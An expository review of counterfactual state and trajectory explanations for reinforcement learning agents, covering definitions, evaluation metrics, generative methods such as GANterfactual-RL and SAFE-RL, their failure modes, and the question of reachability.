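# Counterfactual state and trajectory explanations for reinforcement learning agents

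## What does a counterfactual explanation of a learned agent say?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it learns to act in ways that maximize its total reward. Researchers have built such agents for games, robots, driving and medical treatment. Most store what they have learned in a neural network, and nobody can tell from the network's parameters why the agent chose one action over another. One way to address this is a counterfactual explanation, which describes what the agent would have done, or what would have happened as a result, if the situation, an action, or what earns the agent its rewards had been different.

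*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with Pacman, the Atari game in which a figure runs through a maze eating pills and avoiding ghosts. The agent has a short path to a pill in the top right corner but does not take it. It might be avoiding a nearby ghost, or it might never have learned to recognise the short path. In a second screen, identical except that the ghost is gone, the agent takes the short path. This shows that the agent can recognise the path and that it avoided the path in the first screen because of the ghost.

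That inference is sound, but only for this one screen. It doesn't establish how near a ghost must be before the agent turns away. Other altered screens might also have changed the decision, such as one with the ghost two corridors further away.

### A grid world with keys and ice

A game screen holds too much detail for exact definitions. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) uses a smaller world, a grid on which the agent must pick up a key of any colour, walk to the lock of the same colour and open it. Some squares are ice, and stepping onto one carries a small chance of a large penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step loses 1 point, opening the lock earns 20, and each step onto ice has a 5% chance of losing 50. The agent holds the blue key. It can reach the blue lock in three steps by going right, with one step onto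 ice, or in seven steps by going down, all on dry floor.

The state is everything that describes the agent's situation at one moment, including where it stands, which key it holds, and where the ice and the locks are. Its actions are the moves it can make. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as the three steps to the lock. The reward function is the rule that determines the points the agent receives, and the policy, written $\pi$, is the learned rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

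Mathematicians call a problem of this form a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P$ that gives the probability of each next state once the current state and action are known, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards lying further in the future. The agent tries to maximise its return, the discounted sum of rewards from now on:

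$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy $\pi$. With $\gamma = 1$, going right has a Q-value of $20 - 3 - 0.05 \times 50 = 14.5$ and going down has a Q-value of $20 - 7 = 13$. An agent that has learned these values goes right, over the ice.

### Fact and foil

Someone watching the agent step onto the ice will probably ask why it didn't go around. The question compares what happened with what the person expected, which the philosopher Peter Lipton called the fact and the foil. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviewed research on explanation in philosophy and psychology and concluded that people ask "Why P rather than Q?" even when they leave Q unsaid. In his example, "Because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened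 a door if the foil is leaving it closed, but not if the foil is switching on the air conditioning, because the heat explains both actions.

A contrast also makes the answer shorter, because the answer can leave out whatever the two cases share. In the grid world, both routes earn the 20 points for the lock, so the answer can omit the lock and compare only the four steps saved with the expected ice penalty of 2.5.

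Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that not all explanation is contrastive, because people also ask plain questions out of curiosity, with no foil in mind, and want the whole chain of causes. The contrastive reading is more natural when an action is surprising, because a surprised person expected something else. In practice, it is hard to find out what that person expected. Huber and colleagues' Pacman agents choose among five actions, so there are four possible foils on every screen, even without counting longer plans.

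A foil is an alternative outcome, while a counterfactual is an alternative cause, though writers often conflate the two. In the Pacman example, the foil is the short path and the counterfactual is the screen without the ghost.

### What can change

Four kinds of change recur in work on learned agents, and the grid world has room for all of them.

| What changes | Question | Answer in the grid world | Listed cause |
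|---|---|---|---|
| The state | In what similar state would the agent go down? | One with a second icy square on the short route, where going right is worth only 12 | Features |
| The next action | What would have followed from going down? | Seven dry steps and a certain 13 points | None |
| Past actions | What earlier choice would have avoided the ice? | Picking up the red key, if the way to the red lock is dry | None |
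| The reward weights | How much would ice have to matter for the agent to go down? | A penalty above 80 instead of 50 | Objectives |

Reward weights are the numbers that set how much each component of the reward counts, here the steps, the lock and the ice.

The last column refers to a wider list of five possible causes of an agent's decision. Gajcin and Dusparic took these from a framework by Dazeley and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, and turned each into something an explanation could vary. Features are the contents of the state. A goal is what the agent is currently pursuing. For example, a robot taxi might take a longer route because it is collecting a second passenger, when it would otherwise have driven straight to the first passenger's destination. Objectives are standing preferences, such as a preference for speed over safety in a car that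 failed to brake. Events come from outside the agent, like a blocked road. Expectations are the laws and customs that people impose on the agent.

Gajcin and Dusparic then combine each of the five causes with each of three outcomes that could change (a single action, a plan or a whole policy), which gives fifteen types of counterfactual explanation. The methods they found in 2022 for producing such explanations of agents covered one of the fifteen, in which changed features lead to a changed action. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) have since proposed also explaining behaviours, which are patterns of actions across many episodes. They define a behaviour as any function that assigns a number to a policy, such as the share of episodes in which the agent crosses ice.

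The two rows of the table that change the next action or the past actions don't fit among the five causes. Those five are causes of the agent's choice, whereas in these rows the choice is itself the cause, and the person learns about its consequences. An altered state can show why an agent avoids a ghost without showing whether avoiding it leads to a better outcome. An alternative trajectory can show that the outcome is better, but leaves open what on the screen the agent reacted to.

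### Validity, proximity and sparsity

For altered states there is a standard definition. Given a state $s$ and a desired action $a'$, find a state $s'$ with $\pi(s') = a'$ that differs from $s$ as little as possible. The pattern comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, who wanted people to learn what would have changed an automated decision about them, a refused loan for example. They searched for an input $x'$ that minimises

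$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $f$ is the model, $x$ the original input and $y'$ the desired output. The first term pulls the model's output towards the desired one, the second keeps the change small, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

Researchers score counterfactuals with measures that follow the same two aims. A counterfactual is valid if it produces the intended outcome, and the validity of a set is the share of its counterfactuals that do. Proximity is how close the counterfactual is to the original, and sparsity is how few features have changed. Huber and colleagues scale proximity and sparsity from 0 to 1, where 1 means the image is unchanged. They calculate proximity by dividing the total change in pixel values by the largest total possible, then subtracting the result from 1. Sparsity is the share of pixel values left unchanged.

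For example, an agent might see an image of four pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 10, so the largest possible total change is 40. The agent goes right, and the aim is to find an image for which it would go down.

| Picture | Pixels | Agent's action | Proximity | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 5, 0, 7 | right | | |
| Version A | 2, 5, 8, 7 | down | 1 − 8/40 = 0.80 | 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 |
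| Version B | 3, 6, 1, 8 | right | 1 − 4/40 = 0.90 | 1 − 4/4 = 0 |

Version B is closer to the original but changes every pixel. It also fails at its task, so the pair has a validity of 0.5. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review of the classifier literature, describes the same trade-off between the number of features changed and the total amount of change. When comparing sparsity scores across papers, it is important to check which way the scale runs. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) reports sparsity so that lower numbers are better.

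None of these numbers measures whether a person learns anything. Most of a game screen is background, so removing a ghost barely changes proximity or sparsity, even though its disappearance may be the one thing worth noticing. The measures also work less well when something other than the state changes. Gajcin and Dusparic point out that a new goal and a new pixel value should not count as equally large changes, and that two states with similar features may be many moves apart.

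### Why agents are harder to explain than classifiers

Counterfactual explanations began with classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, trace them to work by Martens and Provost in 2014 on a model that flagged websites with adult content. Each explanation was a set of words whose removal from the site would have changed the model's classification. Such a model gives one output per input, so an explanation can draw only on that input.

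An agent's decisions depend on its earlier actions and on later rewards. The grid-world agent walks towards the blue lock because it picked up the blue key earlier, and it accepts the ice now to collect points later, so nothing visible in its current square explains the step.

Chance also limits what a single imagined trajectory can show. The agent crosses one icy square unharmed nineteen times out of twenty, so the trajectory will show either a safe crossing or a disaster. The reader can't tell from either one that the route is worth 14.5 points on average.

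Explanation methods for classifiers can search the training set, which pairs inputs with correct answers, for realistic alternatives. A reinforcement learning agent has no such set. Its play can be recorded, but Gajcin says in an interview with the website AIhub, *Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning* (2022), that a record of one policy is unlikely to contain the states that a different goal would have led to. Her chess example shows the problem with choosing alternatives by their similarity to the current state. A method that searches for a position in which a certain move would be best may return a board that looks much like the current one but can't be reached from it by legal moves.

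No one shows the agent a correct strategy, and the reward function specifies its goals only indirectly, as Huber and colleagues note. The strategy it learns may therefore surprise people even when it is optimal, so a strange move is weak evidence of a fault.

### Two senses of "counterfactual"

So far "counterfactual" has mostly had its everyday meaning in explainable AI, which is changing the input to see what the model does. Statisticians and philosophers of causation use the word more strictly, for what would have happened in this specific case. Shmueli and colleagues explain the difference using an if-then sentence. Someone explaining a model fixes the "then" (the loan is approved) and looks for an "if" that brings it about, while someone studying causes fixes the "if" (the patient did not get the drug) and estimates the "then".

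Even careful researchers mix up the two senses. Gajcin and Dusparic place counterfactual explanations on the top rung of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", above observing and intervening. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) objects that a counterfactual in Pearl's sense uses what actually happened to update beliefs about the unobserved noise, the chance factors in that case. Varying a function's input doesn't include this step. For a fixed policy, the objection seems right. Feeding the Pacman agent a screen without the ghost is a sound experiment on the agent, but it involves no claim about how the actual game would have continued.

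The estimated chance that a game would have gone differently can depend on whether we simulate it afresh or replay it with the same luck. Suppose the grid-world agent slips on ice 5% of the time when walking and 20% when running. It ran and slipped, and we want to know whether it would have slipped had it walked. A fresh simulation gives a 5% chance, but it ignores the slip, which is evidence about the luck at that moment. Suppose that luck is a hidden number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and that a running agent slips if the number is below 0.20 and a walking agent if it is below 0.05. Since the agent slipped while running, the number was below 0.20, so the chance that it was also below 0.05, and that the agent would have slipped while walking, is 25%.

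The 25% depends on the assumption that one hidden number governs both gaits. If walking and running had separate draws, the answer would be 5% again, and no amount of data on how often agents slip could show which account is right. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) points out more generally that the transition probabilities of a Markov decision process do not determine what would have happened in a given episode under different actions. The paper adds a structural causal model, which computes each outcome from its causes and a noise term, so the same noise can be applied to a different action. It considers a therapist whose patient did not improve and who wants to know which few decisions, taken differently, might have helped.

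### A small literature

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers work up to 2024 and counts 238 papers directly within the field. Five produce counterfactual states and six produce counterfactual sequences, together less than 5% of the total. By comparison, 32 produce saliency maps, which shade the parts of a screen that mattered most to the agent's decision. The survey lists 176 works that explain a whole policy, 90 that explain an action and only 13 that explain a sequence, with some papers counted more than once.

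The count of eleven is a little strict. Saulières puts reward decomposition, which splits the expected reward of each action into named components, under a separate heading, along with a method that shows users what would have followed from another action. Both help explain why the agent didn't choose a different action, so both count as counterfactual explanations in the sense used here. Even a generous count includes a few dozen papers at most, and the settings are narrow. In August 2026, Gajcin and colleagues wrote that researchers had still applied counterfactuals for agents only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. Their own paper adds a simulated bike-sharing network with five stations. User studies are scarce across the whole field, appearing in 55 of the 238 papers.

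## How can a generative model draw a state in which the agent would act differently?

For an agent that plays from a screen, a counterfactual state is an altered screen on which the agent takes the desired action $a'$. The most direct way to make one is to adjust pixels until the agent chooses $a'$. Olson, Khanna and colleagues tried an existing method of this kind on Atari games in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021). Depending on the settings, it returned either the original screen or one covered in snow-like specks.

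Almost every possible arrangement of pixels is noise, and an agent still picks an action when its input is noise, so a search that changes pixels directly can end in noise. Researchers therefore use a generative model, a neural network that learns from many real screens and outputs new ones resembling them. The model builds each screen from a short list of numbers, which is a point in its latent space. A search can then change those numbers instead of the pixels.

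### Removing the action from the picture

Olson's group designed the first method of this type for agents that play from images. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Neal and colleagues, 2019) presented an early version, and the details here come from the 2021 paper. The method splits a fully trained agent's network in two and adds several networks around it. The agent might, for example, play Space Invaders, in which a ship shoots at descending aliens from behind barriers. In this method, $\pi$ stands only for the agent's last layers, so its input is the agent's internal description $z$ rather than the screen.

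| Network | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, first part $A$ | The last four screens | $z$, a list of 256 numbers |
| Agent, last layers $\pi$ | $z$ | A probability for each action |
| Encoder $E$ | One screen | 16 numbers |
| Discriminator $D$ | The encoder's 16 numbers | An estimate of the agent's action probabilities |
| Generator $G$ | The 16 numbers and a set of action probabilities | One screen |
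| Wasserstein autoencoder $E_w$, $D_w$ | $z$ | 128 numbers, and from these back to $z$ |

The training data come from the agent's own play, 25 million steps of it, with one action in five chosen at random for variety. The encoder and the generator learn together to reproduce each recorded screen. Their loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the squared difference between the original and the copy, averaged over all screens:

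$$L_{AE} = \lVert G(E(s), \pi(A(s))) - s \rVert^2$$

The method later changes the action probabilities to see what the generator draws. With this loss alone, changing them has no effect on the picture, because the 16 numbers can hold everything needed to redraw the screen and the generator learns to ignore the probabilities.

The remedy is to strip from the 16 numbers anything that indicates the agent's action. The discriminator learns to predict the agent's action probabilities from the 16 numbers, with the loss

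$$L_D = \lVert D(E(s)) - \pi(A(s)) \rVert^2$$

while the encoder learns to make that prediction uninformative:

$$L_{Adv} = -\lambda\, H(D(E(s)))$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, which is highest when a distribution is even. With four actions, predicting 25% for each gives an entropy of 1.39, while predicting 97% for one and 1% for each of the others gives 0.17. The encoder therefore does best when the discriminator can only predict that all actions are equally likely. The generator must then get the information that determines the agent's choice from the action probabilities. The idea comes from a photo-editing network that encoded a flower's shape and background without its colour, so that a user could supply a different colour.

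The weight $\lambda$, usually 50, needs tuning. If it is too low, the generator still relies on the 16 numbers and the altered screen hardly differs from the original. If it is too high, the encoder discards too much and the screens are distorted. Olson and colleagues chose the value by looking at the pictures, and used 100 for one of their agents so that the changes would be visible. The size of the change the user sees therefore depends partly on the choice of $\lambda$, not just on the agent.

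### Searching the agent's latent space

Olson and colleagues look for an internal state $z$ in which the agent would favour $a'$, then give the generator the action probabilities computed from $z$. They decided against simply setting the probability of $a'$ to 1 because the agent may never be that certain on real screens, and the generator could then produce an unrealistic picture.

The agent's own latent space has gaps that match no real situation. The Wasserstein autoencoder compresses $z$ into a vector of 128 numbers with length 1 and is trained to restore $z$ from it. Its loss also penalizes the mismatch between two distributions (the maximum mean discrepancy), which is meant to close the gaps. The compression seems to keep what the agent needs, since its average game score stayed the same when Olson and colleagues let it choose actions from the restored $z$.

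The search then looks for the point $z_w$ that minimises

$$\lVert z_w - E_w(A(s)) \rVert^2 + \log\big(1 - \pi(D_w(z_w), a')\big)$$

The first term is the squared distance from the original point, and the second falls as the probability of $a'$ rises. The search starts at the original point and moves by gradient descent, taking small steps that each lower the total. The generator then draws a screen from the original 16 numbers and the action probabilities at the new point.

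Three candidate points, with invented values, show how the two terms trade off.

| Candidate | Squared distance | Probability of $a'$ | Log term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original point | 0 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Near point | 0.5 | 0.90 | −2.30 | −1.80 |
| Far point | 2.5 | 0.99 | −4.61 | −2.11 |

The far point has the lowest total, although the agent would already take $a'$ at the near one. Raising the probability from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the total by 2.30, more than the 2.0 that the extra distance adds. That is a large distance, since the squared distance between two points at distance 1 from the origin is at most 4. Olson and colleagues first posed a stricter problem, which was to find the nearest point at which $a'$ is the agent's most probable action. Of these three candidates, the near point is the best solution to that problem. The formula above relaxes the problem so that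 gradient descent can handle it, and its total keeps falling as $a'$ becomes more probable, even after the agent's action has changed.

In practice the search may stop at the near point, because it starts close by and only moves toward lower scores. Weighting the distance would also help. If the distance counted double, the near point would score −1.30 and the far point 0.39. The published formula has no such weight, unlike Wachter and colleagues' formula for classifiers.

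The search may not be worth its complexity. Olson and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the system in ten ways and compared the resulting Space Invaders screens by eye. Without the encoder and discriminator, the altered screens were unrealistic. But when they kept both and replaced the search with raising the probability of $a'$ by hand to slightly above that of the original action, the screens were as good as before and showed a small, meaningful change. They justify the search on the grounds that the agent might never produce probabilities set by hand.

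### Treating actions as kinds of picture

In 2023, Huber and colleagues introduced GANterfactual-RL, which replaced this process with a single image-translation step. An image-translation program can learn from a set of horse photographs and a set of zebra photographs to turn a horse into a zebra, changing the coat while leaving the background unchanged. GANterfactual-RL sorts game screens into sets by the action the agent chose, so one set holds every screen on which the agent went left and another holds every screen on which it went right. Translating a screen from the left set to the right set should change whatever made the agent go left.

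The method uses StarGAN, an existing design that handles several piles at once. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator $G$ produces pictures and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. StarGAN's discriminator has two outputs. $D_{src}$ scores how real a screen looks, and $D_{cls}$ estimates which action the agent would take on it. Training combines three kinds of loss:

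$$L_{adv} = \mathbb{E}[D_{src}(s)] - \mathbb{E}[D_{src}(G(s,a'))] - \lambda_{gp} L_{gp}$$

$$L_{cls} = -\log D_{cls}(a' \mid G(s,a'))$$

$$L_{rec} = \lVert s - G(G(s,a'),a) \rVert_1$$

The discriminator learns to make $L_{adv}$ large by scoring real screens high and generated ones low, and the generator learns to make it small. The penalty $L_{gp}$ keeps training stable. $L_{cls}$ steers the generator towards screens that the discriminator assigns to $a'$, and a matching loss on real screens teaches the discriminator which action goes with which screen. $L_{rec}$ penalises any difference between the original screen and the result of translating it to $a'$ and back to the original action $a$, and has ten times the weight of $L_{cls}$. It therefore penalises changes that the generator can't undo, which is not quite the same as penalising large changes.

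These formulas don't include the agent. Its actions only provide labels for the training screens, so the method works for any agent whose actions someone can record. But the generator learns to satisfy $D_{cls}$, which is an imitation of the agent and can be wrong.

The method depends on the labelled screens, so Huber and colleagues clean them first. They drop screens where the agent acted at random, remove duplicates (agents tend to replay the same few routes), and discard screens for the more common actions until every action has the same number. For the Pacman agent trained to stay alive, this cut 400,000 screens to about 41,000.

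They then compared both methods on five agents, three for Pacman and two for Space Invaders. Higher is better for both validity and sparsity.

| Agent | Validity, GANterfactual-RL | Validity, Olson and colleagues | Sparsity, GANterfactual-RL | Sparsity, Olson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman, standard game rewards | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Pacman, rewarded only for power pills | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
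| Pacman, rewarded for staying alive | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Space Invaders, normal | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Space Invaders, blind to its own ship | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The newer method is also faster, taking about a hundredth of a second per screen, because it needs no search. When Huber and colleagues trained it on uncleaned data for the first agent in the table, validity fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and sparsity from 0.73 to 0.50. Cleaning the data accounts for a good part of the newer method's lead, but validity without cleaning is still well above the older method's 0.28.

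These agents choose among five actions in Pacman and six in Space Invaders, so pictures that made them choose at random would score about 0.20 and 0.17, close to the older method's scores. Huber and colleagues suggest that the older method scores this low because its search raises the probability of $a'$ at a point in the latent space, but nothing in the training checks that the agent chooses $a'$ when shown the screen drawn from that point.

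### When the picture does not produce the action

The caption "here the agent would go right" under a picture is a factual claim about the policy. It is false if the agent goes left on that screen, and nobody can tell by looking at the picture. With a validity of 0.46, more than half of the captions are wrong.

An easy partial remedy is to run the agent on every generated screen and discard the failures. This takes almost no time, but it leaves the user without an answer for many screens, and those screens may not be a random selection. If the generator fails mostly on unusual situations, filtering removes the explanations that people need most.

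High validity isn't enough either. Olson and colleagues chose not to score their screens by the agent's probability of taking $a'$, because that probability can be high for pictures any player would recognise as fake. A later comparison supports this choice. In *SAFE-RL*, Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024) retrained both methods for agents in a highway simulator, a roundabout simulator and three Atari games. This time the method of Olson and colleagues reached a validity of 71% to 100% wherever its training succeeded, and it beat GANterfactual-RL in eleven of twelve comparisons. But in Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman it had overfitted and repeatedly produced the same scenes, apparently because it had found screens that reliably trigger each action and returned them whatever the original looked like.

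Validity is informative only alongside closeness to the original, since a table with one real screen per action would also score 100% and explain nothing. The older method did badly on closeness, altering more than 88% of the pixels in the highway simulator, Pong and Ms. Pacman. The two papers used different agents and settings, so the gap between 17% and 100% is probably due as much to tuning as to the methods.

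### Impossible screens

The best-known failure comes from the submarine game Seaquest. The player controls one submarine, and no training screen contained two, but one of the altered screens that Olson and colleagues published shows two. The 16 numbers presumably still recorded the old position while the new action probabilities implied another, and the generator drew both. Saulières reproduces an opposite case from Ms. Pacman, in which the agent supposedly moves left but Ms. Pacman isn't on the screen.

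The agent's response to an impossible screen tells us something about its network but is poor evidence of how the agent plays, because that screen can't appear in a game. Olson and colleagues reply that most artefacts are minor, such as blur, and that the screens needn't be perfect to be useful. They also found that people rated the generated screens as nearly as realistic as real ones. Participants in Huber and colleagues' later study still complained about artefacts, so the newer method has not removed the problem.

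Generative models can also produce impossible states when the state is not a picture. Gajcin and colleagues rebuilt GANterfactual-RL in 2026 for their simulated bike-sharing network, where a state is a list of 38 features such as the number of bikes at each station. Only 82% of the generated states were possible. The rest broke basic constraints, for instance by putting more bikes at a station than it can hold. The generated states also differed from the originals in about 69% of their features, which is about 26 differences for the user to read. Automatic checks matter more here than for pictures, because a viewer may notice the second submarine in a picture but is less likely to spot one overfull station in a table of 38 numbers.

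### Lost shots and frozen balls

Generative models tend to leave out small objects. A four-pixel shot on an 80 by 80 screen makes up 0.06% of the picture, so omitting it barely raises the average loss. Slightly improving the background reduces the loss more than drawing the shot does. Olson and colleagues counter this by ignoring every pixel already within about 2 of 255 brightness levels of its target, so that training concentrates on the remaining errors. Shots in Space Invaders still disappear occasionally.

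A missing shot is worse than blur because it looks like an explanation. The reader will conclude that the agent moved because of the shot, when the generator may just have failed to draw it. One way to check is to have the generator redraw the original screen with the original action probabilities. If the shot is missing there too, its absence from the altered screen is not evidence about the agent.

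Motion causes a different problem. A single screen from Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is heading, so Atari agents usually receive the last four screens together. GANterfactual-RL generates only the latest one. To test the result on the agent, Huber and colleagues copy it four times, so the agent gets a scene in which nothing moves. They justify this by arguing that the latest screen generally influences the agent most. Samadi and colleagues object that the agent may choose differently on a frozen scene than in play. If so, some of the failures in Huber and colleagues' table come from the copying and not from the generated screen. One could measure this effect by copying unaltered original screens in the same way and counting how often the agent keeps its action.

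### Limiting the change

SAFE-RL, Samadi and colleagues' own method, tries to fix several of these faults at once. It generates all four screens, which preserves motion, and it limits where the generator may draw. The limits come from a saliency map, $m$, which here gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1. One of the losses is

$$L_{fuse} = \lVert (s - s') \odot (1 - m) \rVert_1$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Changing a pixel with a saliency of 0.9 costs a tenth of the change, while altering one with a saliency of 0 costs the full amount. A further loss makes the generator predict the saliency map of the altered screen. SAFE-RL also drops the imitation of the agent and uses the real one, with the loss $-\log \pi(a' \mid s')$, so training directly rewards screens on which the agent takes the intended action. This requires access to the agent's network, which GANterfactual-RL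 doesn't need.

SAFE-RL had higher validity than GANterfactual-RL in all fifteen combinations of agent and environment. Its validity was at least 94% in the two driving simulators and Pong, except for one agent at 60%, but only 39% to 57% in Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman. In an example from the highway simulator, SAFE-RL placed a car in front of the agent to make it change lanes to the right, whereas GANterfactual-RL moved a car off the road.

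Samadi and colleagues also tested what the two saliency losses contribute for one highway agent. Without either loss, validity was 77% and the generator altered 78% of the pixels. The loss that confines changes to salient pixels, used alone, cut the share of altered pixels to 55% but raised validity only to 81%. The saliency prediction loss alone raised validity to 95% but left 77% of the pixels altered. With both losses, validity reached 100% and the generator altered 58% of the pixels.

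Whether the limits help depends on how accurate the saliency map is. Olson and colleagues and Huber and colleagues both cite studies which found that such maps can misrepresent what a network relies on. If the map misses something that matters, SAFE-RL penalises the generator for changing it, and the explanation misses it too. Similarly, an empty stretch of road may have low saliency even if a car placed there would change the agent's action. The penalty is evidently mild enough for the generator to add cars anyway. Samadi and colleagues infer from the smaller changes that their explanations are easier to understand, but they did not run a study with people.

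### Explanation or adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input with a tiny alteration, often invisible to people, that makes a neural network give a wrong answer. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) points out that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations have formally the same definition, since both involve the smallest change to an input that produces a different output. It is therefore puzzling that only the counterfactual explanation seems to explain the network.

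Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, proposes two differences between them. First, an adversarial example must make the model's output differ from the true label, while a counterfactual explanation only has to change the output. Second, they tolerate different distances from the original input, because an attacker wants the change to go unnoticed, while an explanation is useful only if someone notices the change.

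The difference in labels is hard to apply to agents because a Pacman screen doesn't come with a correct action, the way a photograph of a cat has a correct label. To call the agent's new action a mistake, one would need to know the best action on a screen that the game may never have produced. In practice, one can still require that the change be visible and that the screen look like one from the game. A generative model is supposed to ensure the second. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* notes that, for classifiers, work on adversarial examples rarely considers whether the altered input resembles real data.

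Training for higher validity can encourage changes that exploit quirks of the agent's network. The method of Olson and colleagues never tests the pixels on the agent during training, so it has little opportunity to learn such changes, but it often fails to change the action. SAFE-RL trains against the agent itself and succeeds far more often, but this training can reward a faint pattern as much as a well-placed car if both flip the action. Its discriminator discourages such patterns but doesn't rule them out. A stronger check would be to recreate the change in the game, by putting a real car where the generator drew one, and see whether the agent still changes its action.

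### Searching without an original screen

Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, met the same difficulty when they looked for the screens an agent rates as best, worst or most critical. Optimising the pixels directly produced what they call fooling examples, pictures that strongly trigger an action but look nothing like the game. So they, too, trained a generative model on recorded screens, 10,000 per agent, and searched its latent space.

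Their search looks for any realistic screen that meets a target the user chooses. It has no original screen to stay close to and no foil. The target can be, for example, a low Q-value for even the best action, a large difference between the Q-values of the best and worst actions, or a high Q-value for one chosen action.

To stop the model from losing small objects, Rupprecht and colleagues weight each pixel's error by its saliency and add a loss that keeps the agent's outputs the same on the redrawn screen as on the original. They tested this by having the agent play from redrawn screens. In Pong, the agent normally scores 14. It scored −8 with an ordinary generative model, because the model left out the ball, and 14 with theirs. Their method worked less well in Q*bert, a game of hopping around a pyramid, where the score fell from 64 to 31.

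In Seaquest, the submarine has to surface for air before its oxygen runs out. Rupprecht and colleagues generated screens on which a given action has a high value. For every action, not only "up", many of the screens showed the oxygen nearly gone. They took this to mean that the agent hadn't learned to surface, and when they watched it play, suffocation was its main cause of death.

In another experiment, a driving agent was trained in a simulator where pedestrians cross only when it is safe. A generative model then produced screens on which this agent expected a low return. These showed other cars, traffic lights and junctions, but never a person about to be hit. In a second simulator, where pedestrians walked into the road while looking at their phones, the agent ran them over.

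The pedestrian result is weaker evidence for the method than it first seems. The generative model was trained on the same safe simulator as the agent, so it may have been unable to draw a person in front of the car. The missing pedestrians suggested a hypothesis, which tests in the second simulator confirmed. That is still a good use of the technique, and researchers who generate counterfactual states could also watch the agent afterwards. The approach can show what kinds of situation an agent rates badly, but it can't explain a particular action, such as why the agent turned left a moment ago.

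### Work since 2025

Of the few successors, the closest is *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025). A world model is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and some agents learn one as part of their training. Singh and colleagues train a second network on the same recordings in reverse order, so that it predicts the previous state from the next state and the action. When a user asks why the agent didn't do something else, the forward model predicts where the user's preferred action would have led. The reverse model then draws a state from which the agent would have got there by taking that action.

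Singh and colleagues tested their method with an agent that gathers ingredients for a fictional coffee recipe. They moved, blocked or removed objects the agent relied on. The drawn state shows what the agent expected to find, and in a study with 70 participants it helped people work out what had gone wrong. The method learns from the agent's own experience, which should keep the pictures plausible but, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, makes it unreliable in situations the agent rarely visited. As in the method of Olson and colleagues, the training contains no term that checks whether the policy would choose the action in the state that the reverse model draws.

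Image generation has moved from GANs to diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step, and counterfactual explanations for image classifiers now use diffusion models too. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which adds some noise to the original image and then removes it while the classifier's gradient pushes each step towards the desired class. The same procedure could work for a reinforcement learning agent, with each step pushed towards a higher probability of $a'$ instead, but nobody appears to have published such a method.

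The nearest work changes either the question or the system:

- Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, use an image-editing model to alter a traffic light or add a stop sign in a driving model's camera picture, then measure how its internal features respond. They choose the edit first and observe the effect, where a counterfactual state starts from the wanted action and looks for the edit. Their driving model also learned from recorded drives and not from rewards.
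- *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) reviews diffusion models that generate driving videos, several of which come with claims of counterfactual prediction. What they show is the future after a different manoeuvre, not a different present in which the car would have chosen that manoeuvre.
- *Look Back* (2026) turns a diffusion model of the dinosaur game in the Chrome browser into a simulator that replays an episode with the same chance events but a different action. It uses the result to train agents, not to explain them.

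A diffusion model would probably produce sharper screens with fewer duplicate submarines. It would not by itself make the four generated screens consistent with each other, and using the agent's gradient to guide the search would again risk producing adversarial examples.

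## Could the agent ever reach the altered state?

An altered state can differ from the original in very few features and still be many actions away. Gajcin (2025), in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a farmer who asks why an agent predicts a poor tomato harvest. The counterfactual with the fewest changed features might be one in which the farmer had planted beans. Only one feature differs, but the farmer chose the crop at the start of the season, many actions ago. A state in which the field got more water yesterday is a single action away, and Gajcin argues that it would help the farmer understand the agent's reasoning better.

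Some states can't be reached at all, like the earlier example of a chess position that no legal moves lead to. Proximity and sparsity don't detect either problem, because they measure how much the features differ, not which actions lead from one state to the other. They can also rule out a state that looks very different but is only two actions away.

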